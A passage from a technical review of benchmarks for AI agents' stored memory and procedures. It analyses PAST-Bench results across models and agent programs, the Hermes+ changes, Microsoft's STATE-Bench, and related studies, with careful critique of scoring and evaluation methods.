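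Stored state can also lower the score. In the family about the release freeze, Hermes scored 0.518 with stored state and 0.596 without it, a gap of −0.078. In one of these runs, Hermes had seen the correction in an earlier session but later asked the user for the date. Six of the 26 families had negative gaps with this combination of program and model.

### Seven models in the same program

Xue and colleagues ran seven models in Hermes, an open-source personal agent that Mao and colleagues also used in their tests. The table shows the gap for each capability. The overall figures weight each capability equally.

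| Model | Memory | Procedures | Information gathering | Updates | Overall score, off | Overall score, on | Overall gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | +0.23 | +0.09 | +0.11 | +0.36 | 0.52 | 0.71 | +0.20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.33 | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.27 | 0.57 | 0.73 | +0.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.33 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.18 | 0.50 | 0.67 | +0.17 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.12 | 0.53 | 0.66 | +0.13 |
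| GPT-5.4 | +0.37 | +0.19 | +0.07 | +0.34 | 0.51 | 0.75 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.32 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.29 | 0.50 | 0.71 | +0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +0.26 | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.28 | 0.49 | 0.67 | +0.19 |
| Average | +0.30 | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.26 | 0.52 | 0.70 | +0.19 |

(Some gaps differ by 0.01 from the scores beside them because of rounding.)

The large update gaps are encouraging, since an agent that kept following old values could have done worse with memory than without it. GLM-5.1's update score rose from 0.53 without memory to 0.90 with it. But in these families the user states each correction outright, so they don't test whether an agent notices a change the user only implies, which the models in STALE and HorizonBench had trouble doing.

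With stored state off, all seven models did best at information gathering, which also had the smallest average gap between scores with and without stored state. These results don't support the paper's claim that stored experience helps a model most where it is already strong.

Two agents can also have the same gap but perform at different levels. Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 both gained 0.26 on memory, but Opus rose from 0.32 to 0.58 and MiniMax from about 0.50 to 0.77. The paper doesn't explain why Opus started so low.

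### Why procedures added so little

The gap between scores with and without stored state was smallest on procedures for GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7, and on information gathering for three of the other models. Information gathering left less room for improvement because models already averaged 0.61 without stored state. That doesn't explain the small gap on procedures, where models started at about the same level as on memory (0.48 compared with 0.47) but gained only a third as much.

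One cause is that Hermes often didn't save routines in a reusable form. The steps stayed in the record of an old conversation or ended up in several nearly identical notes. In one episode, the user told Hermes to triage support tickets with a saved procedure and not to invent one from a short brief. Hermes had never saved the procedure and produced no answer.

Procedures also give an agent more ways to fail than facts do. Applying a fact may only mean leaving one person off a mailing list, but following a procedure requires the right steps and tools in the right order. With MiniMax-M2.7, the average gain was small because six of the eight procedure families gained between 0.11 and 0.14, but losses of 0.12 and 0.23 in the other two partly offset those gains.

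In *EvoClawBench*, Peng, Yin and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed results when agents wrote reusable skills from their own work. An agent completed a task, wrote a skill based on that run and its grading, and repeated the task in a fresh workspace. In the agent program nanobot, this raised MiniMax-M2.7's score from 91.0% to 94.5% but lowered Qwen3.6-Plus's from 56.5% to 54.3%. GPT-5.4 stayed at about 96%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 77.8% to 1.0%, but it hadn't produced any skills, so bad skills can't explain the drop. Each task ran only once in each condition.

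Saved procedures could still have made the agents in PAST-Bench faster, as shortcuts did for AppAgentX, but the benchmark's score doesn't include speed. Xue and colleagues report average tokens and time per episode, but not separately for runs with and without stored state, so their results don't show whether saved procedures made the agents faster.

Peng and colleagues did count all the tokens needed to write and use a skill. For the models whose figures they discuss, the total was 2.5 to 4.8 times as many as doing the task directly. Their count includes only one reuse, which makes skills look inefficient. If writing a skill took as many tokens as two ordinary runs and each later run used 20% fewer tokens than an ordinary one, the agent would break even after ten reuses. A skill for ordering lunch every weekday could reach that in two weeks, but one for an annual tax return would take a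 decade.

### Checking how the gain came about

Xue and colleagues next kept the model, MiniMax-M2.7, the same and changed the agent program. They compared Hermes with nanobot, ZeroClaw and Agent-Zero, which divides tasks among several sub-agents. "Mechanism evidence" in the table measures whether the agent saved and used its experience the way the researchers expected.

| Program | Memory gap | Procedures gap | Information gathering gap | Updates gap | Overall gap | Mechanism evidence |
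| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes | +0.26 | +0.05 | +0.09 | +0.12 | +0.13 | 0.64 |
| nanobot | +0.06 | −0.06 | +0.13 | +0.37 | +0.13 | 0.57 |
| ZeroClaw | +0.29 | −0.04 | +0.08 | +0.15 | +0.12 | 0.55 |
| Agent-Zero | −0.27 | +0.11 | −0.01 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.39 |

Agent-Zero did much worse on memory and updates when it could use its stored state. Xue and colleagues don't explain why. They also tested two general-purpose coding agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, with this model, and both did better on all four capabilities when they could use their stored state.

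The mechanism-evidence score is the average of five measures, each from 0 to 1:

M = (w + a + u + h + (1 − p)) / 5.

| Symbol | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| w | Whether the agent saved the expected content and number of entries |
| a | How correct its later answers were, counting an answer as 0 if the agent didn't use the expected kind of lookup |
| u | Whether the agent changed its stored state and used the right content after an update |
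| h | How well it did on less similar tasks compared with more similar ones, up to a maximum of 1 |
| p | The share of its saved entries that were irrelevant |

Hermes and nanobot had the same overall gap, but Hermes gained on all four capabilities, while most of nanobot's gap came from updates. Hermes's logs also more consistently showed the agent saving an entry and then looking it up. Their mechanism scores differ by 0.07, but a difference of 0.35 in just one of the five measures could account for that. The paper doesn't report the measures separately or how much the total varies between runs.

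An agent that saves nothing and looks nothing up can still score 0.4 or more, although Xue and colleagues say that 0 means the expected process was entirely absent. Such an agent has w = 0 and a = 0. It also has no irrelevant entries, so 1 − p could be 1, and if it does equally well on similar and less similar tasks, h = 1. Those two terms alone would add 0.4 to its total. Agent-Zero's 0.39 is therefore no evidence of a working memory, and the scores for Hermes and nanobot are less impressive than they look.

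The opposite error could also occur, with an agent losing credit for saving a rule as a skill when the researchers expected a note, even though the skill worked. For future work, Xue and colleagues suggest a more direct test, deleting or altering a stored entry to see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

### Five changes to Hermes

After examining where Hermes failed, the researchers made five changes and called the result Hermes+. Each applies at a different stage of the agent's work:

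| Stage | Problem in Hermes | Change in Hermes+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | The agent plans before consulting its memory | It checks memory before planning an action that is risky or depends on the past |
| Render | Old and current notes appear together | Each note records its scope, current value, old value and expiry date, and the agent sees only the current value |
| Route | Routines remain in old conversations | The agent saves them as skills, ranks them by relevance and revises the closest one |
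| Gate | The agent acts without looking up stored evidence | The program blocks an answer that depends on the past until the agent has looked |
| Close | A correction doesn't reach the next session | The program replaces the old value at the end of the session |

In the release-freeze example, the second change lets Hermes+ show the model 16 June and hide 14 June. The first change helped in a task about sharing meeting notes. Hermes sent the source note to every attendee, including an outside observer who wasn't allowed to have it. Hermes+ checked its memory first and left her out.

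The researchers tested each change separately with MiniMax-M2.7, then all five together. The table's scores without stored state come from subtracting the reported gap from the scores with stored state.

| Version | Overall score, on | Overall score, off | Overall gap | Updates gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hermes | 0.66 | 0.53 | +0.13 | +0.12 |
| With Plan only | 0.62 | 0.48 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
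| With Render only | 0.60 | 0.47 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| With Route only | 0.51 | 0.39 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| With Gate only | 0.55 | 0.38 | +0.17 | +0.06 |
| With Close only | 0.55 | 0.43 | +0.12 | +0.16 |
| Hermes+ (all five) | 0.66 | 0.51 | +0.15 | +0.24 |

The Gate version has the largest overall gap between its scores with and without stored state, but a user would be better off with the original Hermes, which scored 0.66 with its memory, compared with 0.55 for the Gate version. With stored state off, the Gate version fell even further behind, which widened its gap, possibly because it kept trying to look things up when there was nothing to find.

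The overall result for Hermes+ has the same problem. Hermes+ scores no higher than Hermes with stored state, so its gap is larger only because it scores lower without that state. Over three runs, the gap was 0.13 ± 0.04 for Hermes and 0.15 ± 0.06 for Hermes+, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Xue and colleagues don't claim a stable overall gain.

The improvement in updates is more convincing. The score with stored state rose from 0.62 to 0.74, while the score without it stayed at about 0.50. About two thirds of the increase in the gap comes from the release-freeze family, whose gap rose from −0.078 to +0.492. Results also varied more between runs, with an update gap of 0.24 ± 0.09 compared with 0.12 ± 0.01 for Hermes. The two gaps differ by about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but not strong evidence with only three runs of each.

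Results for procedures got worse. The paper calls the decline slight, and the gap between scores with and without stored state did fall only from +0.05 to −0.02. But the score with stored state fell more, from 0.55 to 0.38.

A smaller test suggests that two of the changes interfere with each other. Turning off Render, which structures the notes, raised the procedure gap from 0.085 to 0.108. In one database migration family, the full Hermes+ looked through its skills during both learning sessions but never created one. Without Render, it created a skill in the first session and opened it in both evaluation sessions. Having two places to store a lesson may have made the agent less likely to save the procedure as a skill.

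With MiniMax-M2.7, Hermes+ used about 2.5 times as many tokens per episode as Hermes (31,859 compared with 12,615) but took only 10% longer. The changes affected other models differently. Claude Sonnet 4.6's overall score with stored state rose from 0.71 to 0.77, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell from 0.67 to 0.62. The update score, which was the main improvement with MiniMax-M2.7, fell from 0.69 to 0.49 with DeepSeek.

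### Microsoft's test of reliable procedures

PAST-Bench leaves open whether procedures make an agent more consistent or cheaper to run. Microsoft's STATE-Bench, released in May 2026, measures both. *Introducing STATE-Bench* describes 450 tasks in travel, customer support and shopping, such as changing a booking or refunding an order. The agent has to question a simulated customer, follow company policy and make the right changes to a database. Software checks the final state of the database in some tasks, and a language model judges whether the agent followed the expected process in others.

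The benchmark runs each task five times and reports the average success rate, the share of tasks that succeed all five times (pass^5), the cost per task and a rating of the customer's experience. Without memory, GPT-5.1 succeeded all five times on only about 30% of the travel tasks.

The project page for Microsoft's *STATE-Bench* (2026) describes a separate track for testing memory. The track supplies records of training tasks, from which a memory system can extract procedures to retrieve for new tasks. This makes it easier to compare memory systems on the same experience. In PAST-Bench, the agent has to do the earlier tasks itself and decide what to save, so the test also detects failures like the missing ticket procedure.

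In June, Microsoft's *Making agent memory more reliable, transparent, and production-ready* (2026) reported "about a 5% improvement" on STATE-Bench and a similar benchmark, Tau-Bench, when Microsoft's agent service used procedural memory. This memory stores when a procedure applies and the steps and checks it requires. It is unclear from the post's text whether the 5% is relative or in percentage points, or which measure it refers to.

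These details make a large difference. If pass^5 on the travel tasks rose from 30% by 5% in relative terms, it would reach 31.5%, or about two more of the 150 tasks. A rise of five percentage points would be seven or eight more tasks. If the average success rate rose by five points instead, the effect on pass^5 could be larger still. Suppose every task succeeded 79% of the time and memory raised this to 84%. The share that succeeded five times in a row would then rise from

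0.79⁵ ≈ 31% to 0.84⁵ ≈ 42%.

On any of these readings, procedures helped somewhat, as they did in PAST-Bench. The post doesn't report how memory affected the cost per task, though the benchmark measures it.

### Partial credit, a model as judge and short histories

Because PAST-Bench gives partial credit, a higher score may not mean that an agent finishes more tasks. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Waseem, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) measured both steps and whole tasks completed on 40 shopping tasks, each with six steps that depended on earlier ones. At each step, the model saw only the background, the current question and up to three memory entries. The share of steps completed rose from 23.8% without memory to 31.6% with the memory system Mem0 and 31.1% with another, Hindsight, but the models almost never completed all six steps of a task. If each step independently had a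 31.6% chance of success, a model would complete about one task in a thousand.

The benefit also depended on the model. GPT-5.5 gained the most, and Gemini 3.5 Flash showed no reliable gain. A third system, Acontext, which stores skill descriptions, retrieved the most entries, but its gain was smaller and not statistically significant. Skill descriptions may suit these tasks poorly because the later steps often depend on particular prices and product features.

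PAST-Bench also uses a language model, MiniMax-M2.7, to grade open-ended answers. On 48 answers, the model's score was within 0.25 of the average human score 69% of the time, while two human graders were that close to each other 98% of the time. Many of the gaps between scores with and without the agent's past are smaller than 0.25. Averaging over many episodes reduces random errors, and a bias that affects both conditions equally cancels out when the scores are subtracted. But if the model gives higher scores to answers that mention remembered details, even when those details don't help, the measured gap will be too large.

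The tasks are synthetic. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 helped write them and their grading rules, and both were also among the models tested. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap, but Opus ranked in the middle, so there is no clear sign that helping to write the tasks gave a model an advantage.

Each family has only seven to nine episodes and runs separately from the others, so an agent's memory never fills up with months of unrelated notes, and the test can't show whether experience from one family interferes with another. The test also covers preferences and procedures mostly in separate families, but an assistant ordering lunch needs to know both what the user eats now and how to place the order.

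*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer histories in which these two kinds of memory interact. Each of 20 simulated users had 25 sessions, and 303 of the 360 tasks that required action depended on both personal information and a procedure. Hermes completed 26.3% of the tasks that used tools, Claude Code with its own memory completed 22.4%, and an agent given the correct memories completed 83.9%. Most of the failures therefore came from memory, not from an inability to do the tasks.

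Across the memory systems, failures to connect personal information with the right procedure made up 59.8% of all failures in early sessions and 72.9% in late ones. For example, an agent might know how to order lunch and know that the user has stopped eating pork, but not apply the new diet when ordering. The main comparison doesn't include an agent without memory, so it can't show whether Hermes's stored experience still helped after 25 sessions or had begun to do harm.
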